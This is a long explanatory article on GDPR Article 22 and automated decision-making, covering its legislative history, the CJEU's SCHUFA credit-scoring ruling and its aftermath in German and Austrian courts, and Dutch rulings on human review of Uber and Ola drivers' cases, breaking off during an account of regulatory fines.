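# Automated decisions under the GDPR: the right to human intervention and its reach to AI systems that act in the physical world

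## What Article 22 says and where it came from

Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, restricts the decisions that machines may make about people on their own. It applies when such a decision has legal consequences for someone or affects them about as seriously. It permits these decisions in only three situations and provides for a human to reconsider the outcome. The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018, but the rule goes back to a French statute of 1978.

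Legislators wrote Article 22 for cases such as a bank's scoring model refusing a loan application a few seconds after the customer submits it. The bank knows who the customer is and has fed data about him into the model. The result is a refusal addressed to him, and an employee can reopen the file the next morning and grant the loan. Software also produces the outcome, without a human choosing it, when a self-steering delivery robot misjudges a pedestrian's path and knocks her over. But the company behind the robot probably doesn't know who she is, the robot's output is a movement rather than a decision addressed to her, and no employee can undo the collision.

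The GDPR does not exempt robots, and its preamble calls for protection that is technologically neutral. But the vocabulary of the people who shaped the rule over four decades shows that they were thinking about files, profiles and scores.

### The GDPR's basic terms

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whom the GDPR calls the data subject. A person is identifiable if someone could single them out, even without knowing their name, by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time and the technology available. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous information.

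The duties in Article 22 fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. A bank that decides to score its loan applicants is a controller, and the IT firm that runs the scoring software on the bank's instructions is a processor. A processor that starts to set its own purposes becomes a controller for that processing and takes on the duties.

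Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, behaviour or movements. It overlaps with automated decision-making but is distinct from it. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) illustrate the difference with speeding fines. A fine based purely on speed camera evidence is an automated decision, but it need not involve profiling. If the authority tracks a driver's habits over time and sets the fine according to earlier violations, the decision is based on profiling. Profiling can also inform a human decision, for example when a bank employee looks at a credit score before deciding on a mortgage.

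The GDPR's articles are binding law. The 173 recitals that precede them explain what the legislators meant, and courts use them to interpret the articles, but the recitals themselves are not binding, as Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler point out in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (2022). This matters more than usual for automated decisions because some of the most quoted statements on the subject appear only in recital 71, including that people should be able to obtain an explanation of such a decision and that these decisions should not concern a child.

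Each Member State has at least one independent supervisory authority that handles complaints and can impose fines. The maximum fine for breaching data subjects' rights, including those in Article 22, is EUR 20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is double the maximum for failures in a controller's organisational duties, such as keeping records. People can also go to court and claim compensation for damage. The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activity, or the work of police and prosecutors on criminal offences, for which the EU adopted a separate directive on the same day as the GDPR.

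### The four paragraphs of Article 22

Article 22(1) gives a person the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Profiling counts as one form of such processing. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out three conditions that must all be met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. If a loan officer really weighs the application, Article 22 does not apply, but the rest of the GDPR still applies to the bank's use of the data.

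Under paragraph 2, the rule does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

When a decision relies on the contract or consent exception, paragraph 3 requires the controller to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. At a minimum, the person must be able to obtain human intervention from the controller, express their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable protections, and the Court has read recital 71 as requiring these to include human intervention.

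The right to human intervention therefore applies to automated decisions that the law allows. If a controller automates a decision without any of the three grounds, the affected person has a different complaint, that the decision should not have been automated at all. Article 22 does not cover bad decisions made by humans.

Paragraph 4 also restricts the use of what the GDPR calls special categories of data, including data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. Even where an exception applies, the controller may not base the decision on such data unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable protections must be in place in either case.

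Recital 71 gives two examples of decisions the rule covers: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". In both, software accepts or rejects an applicant using information an organisation holds about them. The recital adds that a decision "may include a measure", which sounds broader than a ruling on an application, but neither example involves a machine that moves.

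### From a French database scandal to the GDPR

*The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces Article 22 back to the French data protection act of 6 January 1978. The act resulted from a scandal in the 1970s, when a news report exposed the French government's plan for a database called SAFARI. The database would have used a single identifier to link the information that the state held on each citizen. The government's bill of 1976 would have banned fully automated decisions by courts and public administrations. Parliament extended the ban to private organisations and, for courts, also outlawed systems that merely support a judge's decision.

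This was unusual at the time. Earlier German data protection laws, including the pioneering act of the state of Hesse, had no such rule. French legislators had no domestic example to point to either, so the parliamentary report of 1977 cited "crime coefficients" in the United States and warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". The report accepted that human decisions might be fallible too. The concern was that officials would stop answering for decisions at all, especially where a computer had to interpret the law.

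The first international treaty on data protection, the Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, did not include this rule. France insisted on including it in Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive (Directive 95/46/EC), which extended it to the rest of the EU. The European Commission had first proposed an unqualified ban. The European Parliament added exceptions and a right to challenge the information and arguments behind a decision. The national governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, disagreed about whether to have such a rule at all and settled on a right followed by exceptions.

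Article 15 gave everyone a right not to be subject to automated decisions that had legal or significant effects and rested on data processing intended to evaluate "certain personal aspects". The directive listed performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct. In its explanations, the Commission feared that powerful institutions would decide on the basis of a person's "data shadow", and that officials would give too much weight to a computer's output because it looked objective. Neither the directive's list nor these fears included a pedestrian in the path of a machine.

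The 1995 rule saw little use over the next two decades, probably partly because it came early. The Commission itself had said that misuse of automated decisions "may become a major problem in future", which suggests that it was not yet one. It also did not help that the rule was in a directive, which takes effect through national legislation. Thouvenin and colleagues record that national legislatures took different approaches. Austria, Belgium, Finland and Germany enacted prohibitions, the United Kingdom gave people a right to object, and Italy combined the two models. A right to object is of little use to someone who does not know that a machine made the decision. And because Article 15 covered only decisions made without human involvement, an organisation could avoid it by keeping a member of staff in the process.

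When the Commission proposed a replacement in 2012, it wrote the provision around profiling. Parliament's 2014 version was far stricter. It gave people a general right to object to profiling and said that profiling with legal or significant effects must not be based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. The word "predominantly" would have covered decisions where an employee signs whatever the computer recommends, but it was dropped in the negotiations. The Council returned to the 1995 model, which focused on automated decisions and used "solely" as the only threshold. Much of the later difficulty with Article 22 comes from that choice.

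The GDPR, adopted on 27 April 2016, still made several changes. As a regulation, it applies in every Member State without national implementing legislation. It introduced explicit consent as an exception, which the Commission had rejected in the 1990s. It also wrote human intervention into the article itself, restricted the use of sensitive data and made violations subject to the new fines. The significance test became slightly harder to meet because the drafters added the word "similarly", so the effect must now be comparable to a legal one.

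The drafters also left the phrase about evaluating personal aspects out of Article 22 and kept it only in recital 71. For robots, this omission may matter more than any of the additions. Djeffal describes a split among commentators over its effect. Some still treat the phrase as an unwritten requirement, which would limit Article 22 to profiling. Others follow the text as written and read Article 22 as a general rule on automated decisions about individuals. A robot that fails to stop for a pedestrian probably has not evaluated any personal aspects of her, so she has little chance of bringing the collision under Article 22 unless the wider reading is correct.

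### A prohibition or a right to invoke

For several years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22(1) is a right that people must invoke or a prohibition that applies automatically. The text calls it a "right", and people normally have to exercise their rights. On that reading, a bank may automate its loan decisions, and it breaks the law only if a customer asks for a decision by other means, no exception applies, and the bank refuses. If Article 22(1) is a prohibition, the bank breaks the law as soon as it runs the system without meeting one of the three exceptions, and it risks a fine even if no customer complains or suffers any harm. Djeffal thought the practical difference was very large, because controllers are tempted to gamble that few people will act when the rule depends on individual action.

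The case for reading Article 22 as a right that people must invoke starts from its wording. It gives the data subject a "right", and the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions use the equivalent word. Article 22 also stands in the chapter entitled "Rights of the data subject", whereas a ban on one kind of processing would have fitted better in the chapter on principles, next to the ban on processing sensitive data. Articles 13 and 14 also require a controller to tell people about automated decisions "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)", and Thouvenin and colleagues argue that the legislators would have had no reason to require notice of something they had forbidden. They concluded in 2022 that Article 22(1) is a right to invoke, while acknowledging that most scholars disagreed.

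However, the consent exception is hard to explain if Article 22(1) is only a right to invoke, because a person content with an automated decision could simply not invoke it. Thouvenin and colleagues themselves call this a powerful argument. Recital 71 supports reading Article 22(1) as a prohibition, since it sets out when automated decisions "should be allowed", which implies that otherwise they are not. The GDPR also has a separate right to object, in Article 21, with its own requirement that controllers draw attention to it. If the legislators had wanted a second right of that kind, they could have put it there.

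Some scholars also argued from the directive on police and criminal justice data, which expressly requires Member States to prohibit such decisions unless a law authorises them. Consistency favours reading the GDPR as a prohibition too, but the same legislators adopted both texts on the same day and wrote "prohibited" in one and "right" in the other, which supports reading them differently.

The consent argument seems the stronger of the two main ones. A duty to inform people about automated decisions would still matter under a prohibition, because it would cover every decision that falls within an exception. Only the cross-reference to paragraph 1 remains odd, and it can be read as describing the type of decision. Thouvenin and colleagues, who take the opposite view, also complain of the "poor drafting" of Article 22, and one odd cross-reference is weak evidence in a text with so many flaws.

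The regulators took their position before the GDPR began to apply. The Article 29 Working Party, set up under the 1995 directive, was the EU's independent advisory body on data protection until the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced it. It adopted the first version of its guidelines on automated decisions (WP251) in October 2017. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2017), a privacy think tank, was among the respondents to the public consultation, which ran until 28 November. In the final version, of 6 February 2018, the Working Party held that Article 22(1) "establishes a general prohibition" that applies whether or not the person takes any action. The regulators thought this automatic protection was closer to the GDPR's aim of giving individuals control over their data.

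Not everyone accepted this. In *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision making*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the London lawyer Elle Todd observed that the UK regulator had spoken of a right that people may exercise. The UK has since replaced its version of the provision with new Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* includes both ideas, opening with the individual's right and then listing the only grounds on which a controller may automate decisions. One Austrian and two Dutch courts called Article 22(1) a prohibition without explaining why.

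The Court of Justice of the European Union ended the dispute on 7 December 2023, in a case about credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA. It held that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle", which can be infringed even if nobody invokes it. The Court relied on paragraph 2 and recital 71, which authorise automated decisions only in the listed cases, and on the purpose of protecting people against the particular risks of automated processing. It treated the duties to inform as extra protections for the individual and saw no contradiction between them and a prohibition. It did not address the argument from the chapter heading.

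The ruling applies beyond SCHUFA. It answered questions from a German administrative court, and such an answer also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, as the Court explained in its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). A company that puts robots on the pavement therefore cannot wait for a pedestrian to assert her rights. If what its robots do to people meets the three conditions of Article 22(1), the company needs one of the exceptions before deploying them.

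## Testing whether there is a decision with a significant effect

Article 22(1) applies only if there is a decision about an identifiable person and its effect is legal or similarly significant. Both conditions come before the question of whether a human took part. Much of the law on them comes from one dispute in Germany over a loan of EUR 5,000.

### What counts as a decision about a person

The GDPR does not define "decision". Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a German lawyer's commentary, describes it as an act of choosing between at least two alternatives that has an effect in the outside world. The act must concern an individual case, but it need not be a formal statement, and a measure aimed only at a practical result can qualify. For example, a bank sets a general rule when it raises its minimum income for all borrowers, and a decision is made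 when its software uses that rule to turn down a particular applicant.

Even very simple technology can make a decision with a significant effect. In 2019 the Finnish data protection ombudsman dealt with Svea Ekonomi, a lender whose system automatically excluded credit applicants on the basis of an age threshold. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) recounts that the ombudsman found this fell under Article 22(1), and objected that age alone does not show whether someone is able or willing to pay. The effect was significant because the system shut people out of credit.

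In lending, recruitment and housing, the person is normally identifiable because their name is on the application. Identifiability is harder to determine when a system reacts to people whom its operator cannot single out, as many machines in public places do.

Helbing adds that a person is not "subject to" a decision if she controls the system herself, as with a smart thermostat she has configured. He would also exclude a lock that only compares a fingerprint with a stored one, because it evaluates nothing about its user, but this depends on the disputed view that Article 22 still requires an evaluation of personal aspects. In his view, only adverse decisions count. Article 22 does not use the word "adverse", but someone who received exactly what she asked for has little to contest.

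### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is Germany's dominant credit agency. It holds records on 67.9 million people and handles about 320,000 inquiries a day, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. Banks, phone companies and online shops pay it for scores, which estimate how likely a person is to meet a payment obligation. SCHUFA scores a person by assigning them to a group with similar characteristics and assuming the person will behave as the group did in the past.

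In July 2018 a woman whom the courts call OQ applied to TeamBank for a EUR 5,000 loan. SCHUFA used a scorecard designed for that bank to calculate a score of 85.96% for her. TeamBank classed the result as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment.

OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal which factors it had used or how much each had counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. In October 2021 that court asked the Court of Justice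 of the European Union whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

The special duty to explain an automated decision falls on whoever takes it. If only the bank had taken a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to give OQ that explanation. The bank might have had to give it but could not have done so, since it generally did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection". It also saw a risk that, where three parties were involved, companies would get around Article 22 if the Court treated the score as only a preparatory act.

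To close a gap in legal protection, the Court of Justice read "decision" broadly, to include "a number of acts which may affect the data subject in many ways", such as calculating a credit score. It cited recital 71, which says that a decision may include a "measure". The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" where the score was too low, and the Court of Justice relied on that finding to conclude that the score affects the applicant at least significantly.

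The Court of Justice held on 7 December 2023 that a credit agency takes an automated decision when it calculates a person's ability to pay and a third party "draws strongly" on the result to establish, implement or terminate a contract with that person.

This test merges the two questions, since whether the score is a decision depends on what others later do with it. Verfassungsblog (2023) observed that the score became a decision because of a factual finding about the banks. The Court did not say how much reliance is enough, and Helbing notes that critics have attacked the judgment for this. Refusing almost all low-scoring applicants is clearly enough, but a bank that refuses two thirds of them is a much harder case. Most of the later litigation has been about how to prove such reliance and who has to prove it.

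### Responsibility for producing a score

Boardman explained in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that, after the ruling, credit agencies as well as lenders must comply with Article 22. An agency whose customers draw strongly on its scores needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2) and must provide the safeguards that go with it. The lender remains responsible for its own part. If its software automatically rejects everyone below a certain score, that rejection is also a decision.

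This is awkward for agencies, because the legal status of their scores depends on how customers use them. The same score can be a decision if a bank turns down everyone below 90%, but only a piece of information if another bank barely looks at it. Helbing reports that agencies protect themselves with contracts that forbid customers from relying solely or decisively on the score. Such a clause is of limited value if the customer ignores it.

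The judgment is limited to credit agencies and estimates of a person's ability to pay. But the Court's concern about a divided process applies equally to a firm that sells fraud scores to insurers or rankings of job applicants to employers. Mike likewise reads the ruling as covering intermediate outputs that materially shape a later outcome. The supplier must be a controller, as SCHUFA was. If it is only a processor, the duty stays with its client.

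### How national courts have applied the ruling

German courts soon disagreed about what a claimant must prove, and some regional courts required fairly little. The Bamberg regional court (LG Bamberg) held in *Immaterieller Schadensersatzanspruch infolge der Mitteilung eines automatisiert berechneten Bonitätsscores* (2025) that passing on a score has a sufficiently serious effect if lenders treat the score as an essential criterion. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the judges inferred this from the score's commercial use and from letters from banks. They accepted that the score need not be the only reason for a refusal.

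A month later the regional court in Bayreuth went further. The claimant in LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) had applied to several banks for consumer loans of around EUR 2,500 to EUR 3,000, and all refused her, mostly without giving reasons. The credit agency argued that she had to prove, for each bank, that the score had been decisive, and that its contracts prohibited customers from processing the score automatically. The court instead presumed that companies which pay for scores rely on them, and required the agency to show otherwise. The agency offered no evidence of how its customers made their decisions. The court awarded the claimant EUR 3,000 in damages and ordered the agency to give her detailed information about her scores.

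The presumption had limits. The claimant still had to show that a company had requested her score and then refused her a specific deal, and the judges went through the agency's list of inquiries with her one by one. They also distinguished small consumer loans, where it would be highly unusual for an employee to re-examine a refusal after a bad score, from large credit decisions, where a lender would normally treat the score as one criterion among several. LG Bayreuth considered that an agency may calculate whatever scores it likes until it passes on a particular score that significantly affects a particular deal.

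Two higher regional courts were stricter that summer. In *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), OLG Nürnberg held that the mere possibility of a score influencing someone is not enough, and found no Article 22 decision. In *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), OLG München refused to stop an agency from scoring a claimant who had not identified a specific decision that rested decisively on the score.

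The court in Wiesbaden decided OQ's own case in late 2025. PPC Land dates the judgment to 19 November, while IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, gives 19 December. TeamBank confirmed that it requested a score for every application, but argued that it also looked at matters such as income and existing debts. The court still found the bank's reliance on the score sufficient, reasoning that a lender with a scorecard made specially for its riskier loans must be giving the result substantial weight. It ordered the Hesse commissioner to take action against SCHUFA, which had to give OQ an individual explanation of her score. The court also allowed an appeal.

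On 21 October 2026, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, overturned the judgments in four SCHUFA cases, which must now be retried in Dresden, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). People can find out how SCHUFA calculated their score only if a company's decision about a contract depended decisively on it, according to Nicolas (2026) in *SCHUFA-Urteil*. Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, reported that the court had made it easier for consumers to prove their case, although SCHUFA need not disclose anything more for now. The outcome seems to lie between the positions of the lower courts, because claimants must still connect the score to an actual decision but get some help in doing so.

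Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), thought that the rulings set a dangerous course for the future and warned against dismissing them as outdated merely because SCHUFA is replacing its scoring model. If people can learn how a score works only after they have been refused a contract because of it, they cannot correct a mistake beforehand.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the VwGH (2026), took a similar position on 11 June 2026. It applied the SCHUFA test and held that the right to an explanation applies only if there was an actual decision under Article 22. It annulled a lower court's ruling from November 2025.

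German law on scoring may also change soon. After the SCHUFA ruling, a draft law proposed a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, but LG Bayreuth noted that the draft lapsed when the parliament's term ended. The consumer federation vzbv nevertheless expected section 37a to apply from November 2026 (*Der neue SCHUFA-Score*, 2026), whereas Helbing says the reform failed. Such a law could authorise some scores, but it would not change whether a score is a decision.

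The Court of Justice returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet*, but that ruling concerned the explanation people can demand. Privacy Laws & Business (2025) listed two further references as pending in October 2025. *Yettel Bulgaria* (C-806/24) concerns automatically generated phone bills, and *Rowicz* (C-159/25) concerns software that assigns judges to cases in Poland. Both are mainly about access to algorithms and source code, so neither looks likely to settle how strongly a third party must draw on a score.

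### Legal effects and similarly significant effects

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status. The clearest examples are the termination of a contract and an official decision issued entirely by computer, such as a tax assessment. The Article 29 Working Party also cited refusing someone a housing benefit and denying them entry to a country.

According to Helbing, the prevailing view in Germany is that a rejected loan applicant has lost no legal right, because she had no right to the loan. Refusing someone a contract can still affect her about as seriously as a legal change, particularly if the contract covers a basic need or she has no reasonable alternative. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice did not have to decide whether there was a legal effect, since a significant effect was enough.

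To judge whether a decision has a significant effect, the Working Party asked whether it could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its impact would be prolonged or permanent, and whether it could exclude or discriminate against people. Decisions about credit, jobs, health care and education are likely to qualify. The Working Party also considered people's vulnerability. Most people can ignore advertisements for high-interest loans, but someone already in financial difficulty who sees them repeatedly may take a loan and fall further into debt.

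Regulators and courts have generally applied criteria of this kind. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, which covers more than 70 rulings, decisions and guidance documents, found that regulators and courts consider whether a decision affects people's conduct and choices, and whether the system used inferences about their behaviour.

Loss of income has been the main issue in cases about platform work. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court considered a system that the ride-hailing company Ola used to fine drivers automatically for poor performance. Mike reports that the court found a significant effect, even though individual fines could be modest, because the fines changed what a driver was owed under the contract and influenced how drivers behaved. The court prohibited the practice.

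The same court found that neither Uber's automated ride allocation nor its temporary suspension of drivers flagged by software for suspected fraud had a significant effect, because neither met its standard of an impactful and lasting effect. A driver who misses one ride loses a little money for a short time, and Uber could lift a suspension. These were first-instance findings, however, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber over drivers whose accounts the company had permanently closed.

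The Italian data protection authority reached a different conclusion about another system that distributed work. The delivery company Deliveroo ranked its riders automatically, and the ranking determined who could get the busiest and best-paid shifts. No single shift was decisive, but over time the ranking shaped what a rider could earn. The authority held that this effect was enough for Article 22 to apply.

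Mike reconciles these cases by asking whether the system merely fails to give someone a particular opportunity or changes their standing for the future. An unassigned ride leaves the driver in the same position for the next one, whereas a low ranking affects every later shift. The distinction fits platform work well but is less useful for one-off refusals. The GDPR gives a single rejected loan application as an example of a significant effect, whatever it does to the applicant's later chances. Applying the distinction also depends on facts that workers may find hard to obtain. A driver who could show that months of automated ride allocation had steadily reduced his income would have a much better argument than one who complained about a single ride.

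Lasting classifications can matter in public services too. The Austrian employment service used a system that predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work from factors including age, gender, health and caring duties, and sorted them into three groups by those chances. Advisers concentrated intensive support on the middle group and gave less to the lowest group. The data protection authority found the system unlawful, but on a first appeal the Federal Administrative Court disagreed because it found a statutory public interest. Mike argues that the effect was significant whether or not the system was lawful, because a person placed in the lowest group could lose support and carry that classification into later dealings with the authorities.

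Helbing considers that personalised advertising and minor price differences do not normally have a significant effect. He makes an exception for prices so high that they effectively exclude a customer. This matches the Working Party's approach, in which the same technique may or may not have a significant effect, depending on whom it affects and how badly.

### Example: a landlord's tenant score

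Suppose a screening company gives each applicant for a flat a score from 0 to 100, based on payment records and previous tenancies. A landlord buys the scores and rejects everyone below 60. A woman with a score of 54 applies and receives an automatic refusal.

The refusal is clearly a decision about an identifiable person, because it concerns her application. Under the SCHUFA test the score is a decision as well, since the landlord draws strongly on it when choosing his tenants. She probably lost no legal right, as she had no claim to the flat. But housing is a basic need, and the refusal excludes her from a home for as long as the landlord would have let it to her. The effect is very likely to be similarly significant, especially in a city with few vacant flats. If other landlords buy the same scores, she may be refused wherever she applies, much as the claimant in Bayreuth was by her banks.

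The landlord would need to comply with Article 22 for his automatic refusals, and the screening company for the scores they are based on. The company might argue that it only prepares the decision and that the landlord chooses his tenants, but SCHUFA made the same argument and lost.

Suppose the landlord stops using the cut-off. He reads each application himself, checks payslips and references, and meets the applicants. He has accepted eight of the last 20 applicants with scores below 60. The score is one factor among several, so it is hard to argue that he draws strongly on it. The screening company has probably not taken an Article 22 decision, and the landlord's decision is a human one.

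It would not be enough for the landlord to say that he considers other factors. TeamBank made the same claim, and the Wiesbaden court was not persuaded. If he had rejected 19 of those 20 applicants, his record would be much like that of the banks, which refused in almost all cases. Even if the screening company's contract forbade him to rely decisively on the score, his record would be better evidence than the contract of what he does.

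A decision can also be missed because it comes early in the process. Suppose the landlord carefully interviews five people for every flat, but his software has already removed everyone with a score below 60. Someone who looks only at the last step will see a thoughtful human choice, but the landlord never saw the application from the woman with 54 points. Helbing takes the view that automated pre-selection does not normally have a significant effect, as it only prepares a later human decision. That may be true for the people who make the shortlist, but it is difficult to accept for those the software has removed, and recital 71 itself lists online recruitment without human intervention among its examples.

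The German rulings suggest that she would still need to show that the landlord obtained her score, that he refused her this particular flat, and that the score was decisive. She can probably prove the refusal from her own correspondence. For the other two points, she may need records that only the landlord and the screening company hold, so her case depends heavily on how far courts will presume that a landlord who pays for scores relies on them.

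## Testing whether a human really took part

Article 22(1) applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing". Regulators and courts ask whether a person had a real influence on the result. A bank therefore cannot escape the rule merely by having an employee click a button before each refusal goes out, although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it.

### What regulators look for

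The Article 29 Working Party's 2018 guidelines set the standard. A controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If staff routinely apply a computer's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The review must be more than a token gesture, so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

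A call-centre employee who can see that the system refused a loan, but cannot approve it, lacks authority. Competence means knowing what a score measures and what it leaves out. Access to data is easy to overlook, but a reviewer who sees only the words "high fraud risk" has no basis for disagreeing with them, however senior she is. Under the guidelines, a decision counts as human if the reviewer weighs other factors before making it, so she needs to be able to see those factors.

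A reviewer's formal authority to overturn decisions has little effect if a manager questions every reversal. The Future of Privacy Forum found that courts and regulators therefore look beyond the individual reviewer to the controller's organisational structure, reporting lines and staff training.

How long a review takes and how often reviewers change the outcome are good evidence of whether the Working Party's test is met, though the test mentions neither. Nobody can consider all the relevant data in five seconds, and if reviewers have not overruled the software in two years, they may not really have the power to do so. The guidelines tell controllers to record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing.

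### The first rulings on Uber and Ola drivers

The most detailed rulings on token human review come from drivers' cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Both companies control their drivers' data from the Netherlands, so drivers from Britain and Portugal brought their claims in Amsterdam.

In October 2020 three British drivers and one Portuguese driver sued Uber for closing their accounts over alleged fraud. They argued that an algorithm had dismissed them and that the law required a human to intervene first. Uber replied that humans had intervened, according to The Next Web's *Uber is being sued by drivers claiming to have been sacked* (2020).

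A separate group of drivers won a judgment first, on 24 February 2021, when the Amsterdam District Court declared that Uber had dismissed them by solely automated decisions. The court gave Uber a week to restore their accounts, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reported. But Uber had not appeared to defend the case, so the court issued a default judgment without examining what the company's staff had done. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to what counts as human involvement.

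In March 2021, the same court ruled on the case of the original four drivers. Uber explained that its software looks for signs of fraud and passes them to a specialised team. The team investigates each signal, using internal protocols and its own experience, and closes an account only if two employees agree. In one driver's case, an automated rule had found that he collected fees for too many cancelled rides in a short period, compared with the rides he completed. Based on Uber's explanation, the court found "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the claim, according to the law firm De Clercq.

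Ola fared worse that month because no employee took part when its system docked drivers' pay. The court ordered the company to explain the logic behind the deductions. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) noted that no Dutch court had previously recognised a right to such an explanation. According to UK Human Rights Blog, the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, knew of no earlier case in which a court had found workers subject to automated decisions under Article 22.

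### Why the appeal court was not persuaded

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided the drivers' appeals on 4 April 2023, in three linked judgments. In the case about closed accounts, the lower court had found that humans meaningfully reviewed the decisions. The Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers, although Uber's description of its procedure had hardly changed.

*Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes that procedure. Software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect fraud. Two members of Uber's operational risk team in Kraków then made the final decision, and the company's protocols required them to analyse facts beyond those the software supplied. This does not sound like a sham, and a company that designed such a process today might reasonably expect it to pass.

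The court wanted evidence that the team had done this work in these cases. Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions on three of the four drivers, and the judges saw no sign that anyone had contacted those drivers or let them give their side. Uber also could not provide examples or figures showing that the team had spoken to drivers after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling. The court concluded that the review was little more than a "purely symbolic act". The three decisions were therefore solely automated, and Uber had infringed Article 22.

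The fourth driver lost on this point. He did not dispute that Uber had interviewed him in person before closing his account, and the interview made it plausible enough that a human had really intervened. Uber had also told him what he was accused of, whereas its messages to the other drivers gave no details.

The two courts disagreed mainly about proof. The District Court accepted a description of the procedure as evidence that Uber had followed it. The Court of Appeal expected Uber to show what its employees had done about each driver, which seems the better approach, since only the company has the records. The requirement that two employees agree did not help Uber, because two people who merely confirm what the software found add no more judgment than one.

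The court treated the lack of contact as one sign among several that nobody had looked closely, so the ruling does not seem to require an interview every time. A reviewer can study a file closely and reach her own conclusion without calling anyone. But a company that never speaks to the people it dismisses will need other proof, such as case notes or a list of alerts that its reviewers rejected.

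The other two judgments concerned access to information, and the drivers largely won those too. They had asked how Uber matches drivers with passengers and sets fares, and how Ola calculates the probability that a driver is committing fraud. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), notes that the court limited the right to such information to solely automated decisions with a significant effect. By granting most of the requests, the court treated these systems' decisions as solely automated and significant in effect. This undercuts the District Court's 2021 view that automated ride allocation does not affect drivers significantly.

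Both companies argued that the information was a trade secret and that disclosing it would help fraudsters. The court thought a complete refusal was disproportionate and ordered them to disclose which factors the systems used and roughly how much weight each carried.

On 5 October 2023 the District Court found that Uber's response did not comply in the case of two drivers and that the company owed them EUR 584,000 in penalties, plus EUR 4,000 for each further day. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union, reports that Uber had sent more details about its human review but almost nothing about the automated part. Uber again argued that the decisions had not been automated. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*, it said that "very specific circumstances" had triggered the alerts and that human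 teams had reviewed them. The District Court refused to reopen that question, which the appeal court had already decided.

### The fine of EUR 824,990,000

While these cases were going through the courts, a complaint from France was being passed to the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main establishment leads cross-border investigations, so the AP took over.

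The complaint covered several subjects and had already led to two fines. In *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber EUR 10 million and objected, among other things, that the company had given drivers guidance only in English. In July 2024 the AP fined Uber another EUR 290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate protection.

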